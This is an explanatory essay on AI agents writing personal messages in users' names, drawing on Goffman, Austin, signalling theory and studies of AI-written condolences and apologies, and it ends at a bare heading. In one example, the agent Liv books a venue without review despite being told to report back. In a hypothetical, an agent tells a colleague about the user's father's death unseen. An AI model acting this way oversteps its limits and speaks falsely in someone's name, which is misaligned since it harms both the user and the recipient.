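# Should AI agents speak for their users in intimate, religious or political settings?

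## What does it mean for an AI agent to speak for someone?

An AI agent is a computer system that can take actions, such as sending an email or booking a table, rather than only produce text for its user. Some of those actions are messages sent to other people in the user's name. By late 2026, several large companies offer agents that do this as part of managing a person's inbox, and people already use AI for messages far more personal than a meeting request. In a San Francisco park, the artist Olivia Tai set out a box and invited passers-by to confess an "AI secret". One had let AI write a breakup text, another had let ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend, and a third had used AI for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday, according to ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026). These anonymous notes show that the practice exists but show little about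 how common it is. They also raise the questions of when it is acceptable for an agent to speak for its user in intimate, religious or political matters, what the user owes the recipient, and what an AI assistant should do when asked to speak for someone.

### The user, the agent and the recipient

The user is the person in whose name the agent writes. The recipient is the person or body that gets the message and, unlike the user, did not choose the agent. Often the message is also about someone else. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people will let an agent disclose, separates the sender and the recipient from the "subject", whose private information the message contains. In one of its scenarios, a friend's agent tells a mutual friend over Messenger about the subject's recent traumatic experience.

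An agent of this sort is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model the user's instruction and material from the user's accounts, such as the last few emails in a thread. The model then produces text, which may be an answer to the user or a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool. For example, it may request a calendar search, or a "send email" function with the address, subject and body filled in. The software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop continues until the task is done. Because the software sends the email, rather than the model, it can stop before sending and show the user the draft.

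An AI agent that speaks for someone usually works through that person's own account, so the recipient sees the user's name and address. The paper *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls these systems "account-level proxies", which can do what the user could do by hand and get all their authority from the user. Meta's agent Muse, which became available in the United States in September 2026, connects to email, calendar, payments and other apps. It runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, so it can keep working while the user does something else (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*).

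An agent can also have its own identity. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built and added to WhatsApp and Signal groups with his friends. For the first few days, Liv's contributions appeared as marked passages in Borges's messages. Then Borges bought the agent a phone number, and it wrote under its own name. An agent with its own name speaks for the user roughly as a secretary would. Most of the hard cases involve agents that write from the user's account and so speak *as* the user.

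### Five levels of delegation

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to an agent as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. Users can delegate messages to different degrees. Suppose Ruth learns that her colleague Daniel's mother has died. She wants to send condolences, and she has an agent with access to her email.

At the level of advice, Ruth asks the agent what people usually write to a colleague and whether to mention the funeral, then writes the message herself. Because she wrote it, she knows what it says and can explain any line if Daniel asks what she meant.

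In drafting, the agent writes the message, and Ruth copies it into an email, changes a sentence and sends it. The agent chose most of the words, but Ruth has seen all of them. She can answer for each line in the sense that she left it in, though she may not be able to say why a particular phrase is there.

Sending after approval looks almost the same. The agent prepares an addressed email, shows it to Ruth, and sends it when she presses a button. The agent again chose the words, Ruth again had the chance to read them, and she is responsible for them because she approved them. The difference is that leaving the text unchanged now takes the least effort, so she may only glance at it. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) lets several agents sort his inbox but rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. He also finds reviewing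 the drafts tedious. A user who found this just as tedious but was less cautious would have a good reason to switch off the approval step.

In the case of a standing instruction, Ruth told the agent months earlier to write something kind whenever a colleague has a birth, a wedding or a death in the family. The agent reads in a staff bulletin that Daniel's mother has died, writes him a note and sends it. Daniel is the first person to read it. Ruth is still responsible for the message, but she can't explain it until she has looked it up, and she may not know that his mother has died.

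At the last level, the agent holds a whole conversation for Ruth. Daniel writes back that the final weeks were hard, and asks whether it was like that with her father. The agent replies using what it can find in her old emails, and he and the agent exchange a dozen messages that evening. The agent chose every word on Ruth's side, and she has seen none of the messages, including Daniel's. If Daniel brings it up in the corridor the next morning, she has to answer for an account of her father's death that she has never read.

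Real products do not always fit a single level. In August 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude the ability to send Gmail replies. The user still has to ask for the reply, but 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* pointed out that it can then go out unread. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, said that users control when Claude needs their approval. Approval for each email is the default, according to Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, and on Anthropic's plans for organisations the account's owner decides whether members may turn it off. When a user asks for one particular reply but never reads it, the case is best classed with the standing instruction, because in both cases no person reads the text before the recipient does.

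As the Gmail example suggests, the level is largely a setting. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. Their scale has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These roles all describe the user's involvement in a task, but a message also has a human recipient, who usually cannot see the setting. Daniel could get the same email through drafting, approval or a standing instruction.

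Borges and Gill call this problem "delegation legibility". When Liv posted in a group, the others could not tell whether Borges had just asked for the message, whether an old instruction covered it, or whether Liv had acted without any instruction. In one group, Borges told Liv to settle a venue with the others and report back, and it completed the booking without any review. The evidence comes from one builder and a circle of friends, but the point hardly needs a larger sample because all three kinds of message look alike on the screen.

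### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the everyday idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who has to stand by them. In ordinary talk we assume that one person fills all three roles, but exceptions are common. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates another person's words. An interpreter at a summit animates a speech whose principal is a politician and whose author may be a speechwriter. In an example from Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007), a woman called Ann tells a story and repeats something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator of the remark, but Don is its author and the one held to account for it in the story.

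Goffman's principal corresponds to the user. Goffman was writing about speech, and the closest equivalent to uttering a written message is sending it. With that adjustment, the roles in the condolence example are as follows.

| Level of delegation | Author | Animator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| Drafting | The agent, with Ruth's edits | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sending after approval | The agent, subject to Ruth's veto | The agent, once Ruth releases the message | Ruth |
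| Sending on a standing instruction | The agent | The agent | Ruth, who has not read the message |
| Whole conversation | The agent, turn by turn | The agent | Ruth, for statements she does not know about |

Users who let an AI agent speak for them first give up the role of author, and they do not always admit it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a finding by Draxler and colleagues that people feel little ownership of text an AI wrote for them but still declare themselves its authors.

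The last column lists the user as principal throughout, but the user may not fully fit that role. Goffman describes the principal as the person whom the words commit and whose beliefs they tell. A politician with a speechwriter fits both parts of that description, because the politician reads the speech and adopts it. When nobody on the user's side reads the message, it can commit the user without telling what the user believes. Ruth's standing instruction commits her to "I was so sorry to hear about your mother" before she has heard anything. Goffman's author also picks the sentiments, so the agent is already proposing what Ruth feels when it drafts, but at that level she can compare the proposal with what she does feel.

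The phrase "answer for" also has two senses: to answer for a message can mean taking responsibility for it or being able to explain it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that responsibility stays with the human side however much of the execution a machine takes over, because language models lack goal-directed behaviour and independent decision-making. That premise is hard to reconcile with agents that carry out long tasks unaided, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. An employer is responsible for a letter that a clerk sends on the firm's paper, even though the clerk has goals. Delegation does erode the ability to explain a message, and the same paper usefully describes a growing delay between what the system does and when a person looks at it.

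### From suggested replies to whole conversations

Researchers had a name for part of this before agents could do most of it. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) defined the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve that person's communicative or interpersonal goals. Their everyday examples were autocorrect, predictive text and Gmail's "smart replies", a choice of short machine-written answers. They proposed comparing such systems by how much of the message the AI changes, the medium, the goal, whether the AI works for the sender or the receiver, and its autonomy, or how far it can act without the sender's supervision. For autonomy they borrowed the economists' terms "principal" and "agent", in which the principal is the person who delegates. Here that person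 is the user, who is also the principal in Goffman's sense, but for a different reason.

Even smart replies seem to have shifted some blame away from conversation partners in an early experiment by Hohenstein and Jung, which Hancock and colleagues cite. When conversations about a task went badly, participants held their partners less responsible if smart replies had been in use. Recipients may therefore not always see the user as the one who is answerable.

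The 2020 paper anticipated automated birthday wishes, automated online dating conversations, and a candidate's bot that talks to more voters than the candidate ever could. But with the tools of the time, users still picked each message. Agents can now send messages without review and keep up an exchange over many turns. Muse can send emails autonomously. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Duet*, the company's personal agent can handle a user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and message the user only when something needs their attention. Liv once telephoned a restaurant for Borges, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, and had the booking confirmed within three minutes.

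The older categories don't fit this case well. Hancock and colleagues left out conversations with bots that represent nobody, such as Siri or Alexa, because they were interested in AI that operates between people. Daniel's evening exchange looks like a conversation between two colleagues, but only one of them is taking part. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) starts from a typology that separates the AI "co-author", which helps one person write to another, from the AI "converser", which does the talking itself. An agent can switch between these roles within a single task. Jang and Sundar argue that once an agent decides for itself what to do and when, even an attentive user will struggle to say whether the agent is the source of a message or only the channel. They are concerned with users, who at least know that there is an agent, whereas Daniel may not.

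### When the speaker is part of the message

Many messages that agents send don't raise this difficulty. "Can we move the meeting to three?" works equally well whoever writes it, so Ruth's assistant could sign it. "I have been thinking about you all week" is different because it describes Ruth's own thoughts.

Intimate, religious and political messages belong together because their meaning depends partly on who is speaking. Without that speaker, the same words mean something different. A love letter expresses what a particular person feels, and a dating profile, which an agent can now also write, describes the person a stranger would be meeting. A blessing comes from someone who holds an office or shares a faith, and "I am praying for you" means that somebody is praying. A letter to a legislator shows that one more constituent cares enough to write, and a campaign text, which may now come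 from an AI system, states where a candidate stands.

In Goffman's account, a principal speaks in some capacity, such as a friend, a pastor or a constituent, and by choosing it partly chooses the listener's capacity too. A message from Ruth as a friend addresses Daniel as a friend and invites the kind of reply one gives to friends. The capacity can also be an institution's. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* observes that a teacher who writes to a pupil's parents speaks for the school.

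Whether a message counts as intimate, religious or political depends on the message itself, and the setting is only a rough guide. A church's notice about parking is not a religious message in this sense, whereas Ruth's condolences are personal even though they are sent by work email. The line is also not fixed. Hancock and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people might accept AI help in business dealings, where they expect some strategy, but find the same help deceptive between romantic partners. They expected such norms to change as the technology spread.

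## What does a personal message lose when its sender did not write it?

Daniel can't tell from the words "I was so sorry to hear about your mother" whether Ruth or her agent wrote them, so anything the agent's version lacks must lie outside the text. Ruth may not feel the sympathy the note expresses. Even if she does, Daniel may no longer be able to infer it from the note. Ruth may also have skipped some thinking she would have done if she had written it herself.

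### Sincerity

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) that some utterances are actions. A person who says "I apologise" is making an apology, not reporting one. Such acts can fail in two ways. In a "misfire", the act doesn't happen. If a stranger smashes a bottle against a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*, the ship still has no name, because nobody appointed him to name it. In an "abuse", the act happens but is hollow. Someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised, and someone who says "I condole with you" without sympathy has still offered condolences, though insincerely. Austin thought that apologies, thanks, condolences and similar social responses left "a special scope for insincerity".

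In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle linked each kind of speech act to the mental state it expresses, which he called its sincerity condition. A statement expresses belief, a promise expresses intention, and an apology expresses regret. The speaker expresses the state even when he doesn't have it, which is how an insincere apology misleads. Searle classed apologies and condolences as "expressives", whose point is to express a feeling about something that both sides take for granted. Daniel already knows that his mother has died, so the point of Ruth's note is to express her sorrow, and little of that point remains if she doesn't feel it.

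Neither philosopher requires the speaker to have composed the words. People marry by saying a formula, "I do". *Authenticity*, from The Bullshit Machines, quotes the writer Ted Chiang in a lesson on AI and apologies. He makes the same point about "I'm sorry", saying it doesn't matter that countless people have said it before. So a user who feels grief meets the sincerity condition by reading the agent's words, finding that they fit and sending them.

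Approval doesn't guarantee sincerity, though. Fowlie (2026), in *Sincerity*, gives the example of a student who asks a language model to write an email to a professor saying "whatever it takes" to secure a summer placement, including that the student loves the field. The student could read and approve every line and still not mean it. This kind of insincerity predates language models, but the student no longer has to write the false enthusiasm.

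An apology requires more of its sender than condolences do. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full, "categorical" apology. They include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle at stake, committing to reform, and having the right intentions and emotions. Smith treats the list as an ideal, and a real apology can lack some of the features. But suppose Ruth missed a deadline and left Daniel to face an angry client. Her agent drafts an apology saying that she should have warned him sooner and will do so in future. If she skims the draft, sees a nicely worded "sorry" and sends it, she has accepted an account of her fault and promised to change without considering either. Even if she is full of regret, she may not mean the apology she sent.

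The agent can't supply what Ruth leaves out. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots, which constantly apologise for their own mistakes, produce the form of an apology without the regret or first-person attitudes behind it. Other philosophers think language models may have something like beliefs. This dispute doesn't matter much here, because an agent capable of regret would still have its own regret, not Ruth's.

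If the note went out on Ruth's standing instruction before she had read it or heard that Daniel's mother had died, she can't have been sorry about the death. The note's message to Daniel, that she heard about his mother and was sorry, is therefore false. The instruction may express a real general attitude, that she is sorry whenever a colleague loses someone, but that doesn't make the message about his mother in particular true.

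It is even doubtful that Ruth offered condolences at all. Austin describes an anxious parent who says "he promises, don't you Willy?" and observes that Willy hasn't promised unless he says so himself. He also notes that people sign written utterances because, unlike spoken ones, they aren't tied to the person they come from. Here the agent supplied the signature too. The note could count as an abuse, an act that is Ruth's because she authorised it months ago but is hollow, or as a misfire, a text with her name on it and no act of hers behind it. Advance authorisation seems enough for an automatic "thank you for your order". For a condolence, "misfire" fits better, because Daniel wants Ruth to respond to his loss and she hasn't done so.

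According to *Asymmetric Communication*, model output that no human reads has no communicative standing. The note would have had none if it had stayed unread in Ruth's drafts folder. But Daniel has read it and taken it as hers, so it already counts for him, though not yet for her. When she finds out, she can read it and tell him that she means it, but her condolences would begin only with that second message.

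### Effort as evidence

Suppose that Ruth does care. Daniel has to infer that from what she does. In signalling theory, which economists developed to explain how people convey hidden qualities, a signal is more credible the more it demands of the sender. Zhu and Molnar (2025) apply this to personal messages in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. A handwritten apology is more convincing than a text message because it takes more time, is harder to fake and is easier to verify. Gonzales argues in *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul* that an apology from an algorithm suggests the relationship wasn't worth the 20 minutes it would have taken to write one.

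Battisti (2025) objects in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* that some people apologise well with little effort, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. This is a problem for the view that effort is valuable in itself, but less of one for signalling theory, which focuses on how burdensome the apology would be for someone who doesn't care.

A small model with invented numbers makes this clearer. Daniel has 100 acquaintances, of whom 60 care about his loss, and 15 of those 60 find writing hard. Every acquaintance wants Daniel to believe that they care, and values this at 4 times the probability he assigns to it. On the same scale, the effort of writing is 2 for the 45 who care and write easily. It is 6 for the 15 who care but struggle to find the words, and for the 40 who don't care and have to invent their sympathy.

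| Acquaintances | Number | Cost of writing unaided | Write without AI | Write with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and write easily | 45 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Care but find writing hard | 15 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Do not care | 40 | 6 | No | Yes |

Without AI, the 45 people who care write to Daniel, because being fully believed is worth 4 to them and writing takes 2 in effort. The other 55 don't write, because it would take them 6 in effort, more than they could gain from any letter. Daniel is therefore right to be certain that every letter he gets comes from someone who cares.

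Now suppose an agent can write the letter at a cost of 0.5 to the sender, and Daniel can't tell the difference. If all 100 write, he can conclude only that each sender has a 0.6 probability of caring. That belief is worth 2.4 to the sender (4 × 0.6), so everyone still gains. Nobody has a reason to stop as long as Daniel would think a silent acquaintance clearly less likely to care than one who writes. The 45 who had been writing unaided have no reason to continue doing so, because it would cost them 2 to produce a letter that looks the same.

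Daniel now learns nothing new from a letter, because he already knew that 60 of his 100 acquaintances cared. Forty of the letters are hollow, and he can't tell which. But he now hears from 15 caring people who used to be silent. Only 15 of the 55 silent people cared, so he could put the chance that any one of them did at only about 27 percent. Now he puts it at 60 percent. The people who write easily lose a little because he is no longer certain that they care, and their net gain falls from 2 to 1.9.

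People like the 15 exist. According to a sermon illustration in Christianity Today, some people who struggle to find the right words for a friend in crisis choose to say nothing. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, thinks that getting help can itself be an act of care when people feel unable to express themselves as the recipient deserves. She adds that frowning on visible social scripts disadvantages neurodivergent people, who may find explicit scripts easier to work with. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, in which people most often described AI as a translator for a feeling they already had. But few people who felt nothing and used AI to hide it would say so online. The study therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio of indifferent senders to tongue-tied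 ones, and the balance between the model's two results depends on that ratio.

The result also depends on Daniel being unable to tell which letters the agent wrote. If he could, the 45 would go back to writing unaided, and he would believe them fully. The agent's letters would then come only from the other 55, and he would give each of them the same 27 percent as when they were silent. So in this model, AI helps the people who find writing hard only if it also hides the people who don't care. Outside the model, people who find writing hard could show that they care in other ways, such as coming to the funeral.

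An experiment by Zhu and Molnar suggests that recipients don't become more doubtful, contrary to the model's assumption. They showed 647 Americans an email in one of four hypothetical scenarios. They told some participants that a person had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest heard nothing about its origin, as in ordinary life, and formed almost the same impressions of the sender as those told that a person had written it. Yet 46 percent of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even participants who were told that the source was uncertain formed overly positive impressions. In a later account for the University of Michigan, which covers two experiments with more than 1,300 participants, Molnar also concludes that most people don't consider that AI may have written a message.

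In the model's terms, the probability hasn't fallen to 0.6. All 100 senders get nearly the full 4 at a cost of 0.5, and Daniel is wrong about 40 of them. These were hypothetical emails in early 2025, and suspicion may have grown since. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that when messages carried an AI label, people saw them as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

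The best evidence from real behaviour comes from a job platform. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that before language models, applicants who put more effort into a written application sent employers a stronger signal. In applications written with the platform's own AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal. The average signal was still higher than before at every level of effort. Even among applicants who didn't use the tool, effort predicted the signal less well than it had before. Job applications differ from condolences, but this is the kind of change the model predicts, in which the writing improves and readers can no longer use it to tell who made an effort.

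A message can be convincing even when it takes little effort to write. Zhu and Molnar cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's idea of a "mental proof", an observable action that lets others infer what someone thinks, intends or values. If Ruth mentions something Daniel told her about his mother two years ago, that one sentence shows she was listening. But an agent with access to her inbox could find the same detail, and mentioning it would then show only that Daniel had once written it down.

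### Working out what one feels

The work of writing a personal message helps the sender be believed, and Weirich also sees it as part of what the sender gives. She argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, and that thinking through how to express care is itself an act of care. When ChatGPT writes the message, some of that thought is missing.

Battisti develops a similar view through an invented couple, Jamie and Kia. After an argument, Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies and sends them. The replies match what Jamie intends, and the couple make peace. Battisti thinks Jamie has still wronged Kia, and that neither secrecy, laziness nor lack of commitment fully explains why. Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie told her about using ChatGPT, and using it could even show that Jamie badly wants to put things right.

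In his own explanation, Battisti separates two kinds of obligation between partners. Someone who is bad at mowing the lawn can pay a gardener, because only the result matters. But if their partner's sister dies, they can't pay a psychologist to console their partner, even one who would do it better, because their partner wants *them* to do it. This second kind of obligation requires what Battisti calls second-person authenticity, which has two conditions. The person must go through the thinking and feeling that the act requires, and the act must be consistent with the character their partner knows. A model with access to all of Jamie's old messages might imitate that character well enough to meet the second condition, but Jamie would still fail the first.

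The psychologist example is more extreme than Jamie's case, as Battisti acknowledges. The psychologist replaces the partner altogether, while Jamie still reads and chooses the replies, and might think hard about a draft. Battisti accepts translation, grammar checks and "Socratic" conversations in which an AI or a friend helps Jamie understand the quarrel before talking to Kia. He objects to ready-made replies, whether they come from an AI or a friend.

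Some of Wang and Luppi's material supports the idea that composing a message helps people find out what they feel. They separate "feeling labor", the inner work of having an emotion, from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into words that a partner can receive, and argue that people can readily delegate only the second. But the two sometimes happen together. One Reddit user couldn't tell anger from hurt until "I started typing it out to ChatGPT and it asked me something back". AI helped that user work out the feeling, so using it doesn't always prevent this kind of discovery. Participants in another study that Wang and Luppi cite, however, worried that AI could convince people they felt more or less than they did.

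It seems to matter whether the AI asks a question or offers a finished sentence. If Ruth writes to Daniel herself, she may get stuck after the first line, realise she is thinking about her own father's funeral, and decide to phone Daniel instead. If the AI gives her a fluent draft, she is less likely to get stuck.

Over the longer term, people who stop writing such messages may get worse at it, and at related skills such as noticing what another person needs to hear. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this sort of loss moral deskilling. It is plausible, since most skills fade with disuse, but Wang and Luppi's collection can't confirm it because people's accounts of what they did don't show whether their skills have declined. People might instead improve, because reading many good apologies could teach them how to make one. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for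 months and then ask them to write unaided.

There is somewhat more evidence that AI makes personal writing uniform. Users in Wang and Luppi's material repeatedly described the AI's versions as smoother and more therapeutic than their own drafts, with more "I-statements" (sentences about the speaker's feelings rather than the other person's faults). One recipient complained that the long, emotional messages had all started to sound identical. Wang and Luppi suggest that a few models are spreading one largely Anglophone, middle-class way of talking about emotions. The users' accounts are anecdotes, and the search terms favoured couples with a grievance.

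*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measures the loss more objectively, by testing how well computer programs identify authors after an AI has rewritten their texts. Such programs can often identify an author from habits such as punctuation, sentence rhythm and the use of small words like "of" and "but". If they do worse on the rewritten texts, the AI has removed some of what distinguished the writers. Daniel recognises Ruth partly by those habits, so a slightly awkward note in her usual style would tell him more about who wrote it than a graceful one that any colleague might have sent.

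### Greeting cards, borrowed poems and Cyrano

People don't consider it deceitful to send a printed sympathy card, even though a stranger wrote the verse. They also read other people's poems at funerals and mean what they say. If borrowed words can be sincere in these cases, it is hard to see why an agent's words could not be sincere too.

Part of the answer is that a sympathy card has a widely shared meaning, roughly "I care, I'm thinking of you", which AI condolences don't yet have (Everyday Sociology Blog, *When Is Emotion "Real"?*, 2026). Daniel pays little attention to the verse and notices that Ruth bought a card, signed it and posted it.

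Senders seem to feel this difference. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026) reports five experiments in which people felt guilty about using AI for heartfelt messages because they saw it as dishonest. The guilt was stronger when the recipient was close to them and weaker when the message was never delivered. *Using AI for Heartfelt Messages Triggers Self-Guilt*, an article by the same researchers, reports that people felt no guilt about preprinted cards, which nobody takes for the sender's own words. Guilt is evidence of what people believe about their conduct and doesn't prove that they did wrong. But the contrast with cards suggests that taking credit for the words troubles people more than borrowing them. If everyone came to expect AI-written notes, senders might feel less guilty, but the notes might also mean less.

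Messages written by human ghostwriters can disappoint people too. After a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter that staff had produced with ChatGPT, and apologised when people objected. Weirich points out that the usual process isn't so different, since an administrator looks up similar letters and adapts them. She also thinks people could reasonably be disappointed if a mother wrote her teenager's apology or a university paid a freelancer to express its sympathy. Her best example is a man who writes a love letter himself and, after the relationship ends, sends the same letter to someone new, even though he didn't write it for her.

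The love letter and the funeral poem show that writing the words oneself is neither necessary nor enough. The person who reads the poem at the funeral has looked for something that fits the person who died, while the man who reuses his old love letter hasn't thought about the new recipient at all.

Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897) contains both kinds of borrowing. Christian loves Roxane but can't express it, so the eloquent Cyrano, who secretly loves her too, writes his letters. Christian is sincere, but Roxane takes the letters as evidence of what he is like and falls in love with a mind that isn't his. Later, when the two men are away at war, Cyrano writes to her twice a day in Christian's name without telling him. Moved by these letters, Roxane comes to the camp, and Christian has to respond to her love for words he has never read. He is no longer borrowing Cyrano's words,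 because he doesn't know what they are. A user takes the same step when they go from asking an agent for drafts to giving it a standing instruction to write for them, although Cyrano at least meant what he wrote.

Adopting someone else's words takes more than permission to send them. The user has to read them with the recipient in mind, compare them with her own thoughts and feelings, and be ready to change them. One way to check whether Ruth did this is to imagine that the agent's draft had included "I still remember your mother's laugh at the summer party", when Ruth had never met the mother. If Ruth would have caught the mistake, the sentences she left in are hers in much the way that a well-chosen poem is. Otherwise, she hasn't adopted even the true sentences, which are true only by luck.

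Whether a user has adopted an agent's words depends only partly on how much she delegated. She can paste in a draft without reading it properly, or think carefully before pressing "approve". But she can't have adopted words that the agent sent on a standing instruction or in a conversation it held for her. Words that Ruth has adopted are probably enough for a colleague like Daniel, but Kia may be entitled to more from Jamie. Battisti says that what partners must do in person depends on what they can reasonably expect of each other, and many couples expect an apology to come from the person who owes it, however badly it is worded.

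## How are people judged for using AI in condolences, apologies and family messages?

Suppose Daniel finds out that an agent drafted Ruth's note about his mother. He may now think less of the note, or of her, even though the words haven't changed. Psychologists have mostly studied this reaction by describing a sender to strangers and asking what they think. The strangers tend to judge the sender harshly, even when she did most of the work herself.

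### The penalty for personal tasks

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. The researchers pre-registered the studies, recording their plans in advance so that they had less room to choose an analysis for its result. Participants judged people who had used tools such as ChatGPT for practical tasks, such as writing computer code, a dinner recipe or a daily schedule, and for "socio-relational" ones, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, also mentions a marriage proposal and a city tour planned for a friend, which is partly a practical task and partly a favour.

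Participants often thought worse of people who used AI for a task than of people who did it themselves, and the difference was greatest for tasks involving personal relationships. They saw someone who used AI for a personal message as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. They also valued the work itself less. According to Collins, people thought worse of the sender even when the message was well written.

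Claessens and colleagues explain this partly by effort. AI saves work on both recipes and love letters, but participants took the saved effort on a love letter as a sign that the sender cared less and that the letter was less authentically her own. Using ChatGPT for a recipe may also make a cook look lazy, but people don't rely on recipes to learn how the cook feels about them.

In the condition most favorable to AI users, as Gonzales describes it, the user asked AI for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its text, and was completely open about this. When the task was a love letter, wedding vows or an apology, participants still rated that person as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. For code and recipes, they thought the user had made less effort but was no less moral or warm. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*,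 a web summary of the research, adds that the penalty for personal messages remained even when users finished the task themselves and gave good reasons for using AI.

This is close to advice, the lowest level of delegation. A note that Ruth wrote in this way could be sincere by Austin's or Searle's standard, but participants applied a stricter one. They may have thought that someone who really loved her partner would have had ideas of her own, or they may have disliked the mention of ChatGPT. A study could test this by comparing Ruth with a sender who got the same ideas from her sister.

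### A note to a friend in hospital

Strangers seem to judge condolence notes like Ruth's in the same way. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that AI help made the sender of a condolence message seem less warm, according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, better show how large the drop can be and include a human ghostwriter for comparison.

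Their 120 participants read about Anna, who was in hospital. Half read that she had just had her first child, and half that she was terminally ill and receiving palliative care. Anna's friend Roberta had sent flowers with a short printed note, in which she promised to be with Anna "with all my heart". Participants rated the note from 1 to 5. The researchers then told 40 participants that Roberta had written it herself, 40 that she had used ChatGPT, and 40 that she had asked the florist to write it. All of them then rated the note again.

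| Who wrote the note | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 → 4.35 | 4.42 → 4.22 |
| The florist | 3.80 → 2.15 | 4.35 → 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 → 2.08 | 4.42 → 3.40 |

Dorigoni and Giardino's tests found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the florist on either measure, although they conclude that ChatGPT caused the steepest declines. The florist's note lost almost as much authenticity as ChatGPT's. Participants apparently cared much more about whether Roberta had written the note herself than about who had written it for her.

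The fall in authenticity was large, but "authentic" is ambiguous. A participant could call the note inauthentic because Roberta didn't write it, while still believing that she was worried about Anna and had sent the flowers out of love. The fall in respect is harder to explain away. Respect fell by about one point for ChatGPT, to slightly above the middle of the scale. Some of that fall may come from the method, because even the note that Roberta wrote herself lost 0.2 points when participants rated it a second time. Asking participants to rate the same note twice, with one new fact in between, can also lead them to think that the fact should matter.

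These figures combine the results for the new mother and the dying patient. The experiment had only 20 people for each combination of patient and author, too few to establish whether people are stricter about messages to the dying.

### Apologies and forgiveness

An apology usually asks for forgiveness, so researchers can measure both whether it seems sincere and whether people forgive. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work. When the person at fault chose to use AI tools for the apology, participants found it less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Admitting the use of AI didn't help.

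The one exception was when the person apologising had three AI tools available and used only one. Participants found that apology as authentic as an unaided one. Zhu and Molnar describe this limited use as translation or grammar correction. Glikson and Asscher suggest that it keeps the final wording close to what the person meant to say.

This seems to conflict with the British studies, where even the most favourable case, modest use of AI, counted against the sender. The kind of help could explain the difference. A grammar checker corrects an apology that is already written, whereas someone who asks for ideas may not yet know what she is sorry for. Daniel would presumably mind less if Ruth had the spelling corrected in her apology for the missed deadline than if ChatGPT had worked out what she did wrong. Or participants may have given people credit for restraint when they used only one of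 three available tools. The results could also differ because forgiving a colleague is a different task from judging someone's wedding vows.

Both sets of results leave open whether AI makes the sender look bad or only stops her from looking good. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* separates these possibilities by also testing unpleasant messages. In its first study, participants imagined that a neighbourhood event they had organised with a friend, John, went badly, and that John then sent them a message apologising or blaming them. Some saw a line at the end saying that AI had helped. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one give a score of 8/12, or 0.67, so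 the message counts as evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means that the message is evidence of neither warmth nor coldness.

A second study found that people saw the sender of an AI-assisted apology as less warm than the sender of an unassisted one, but saw the sender of AI-assisted blame as less cold. So people seem to treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's warmth or coldness, rather than treating AI use as a sign of bad character. If so, an apology that Ruth wrote with AI would improve Daniel's opinion of her less than one she wrote alone. That would still be a loss for her if she had just let him down, because his opinion of her would already be low.

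### Guilt and double standards

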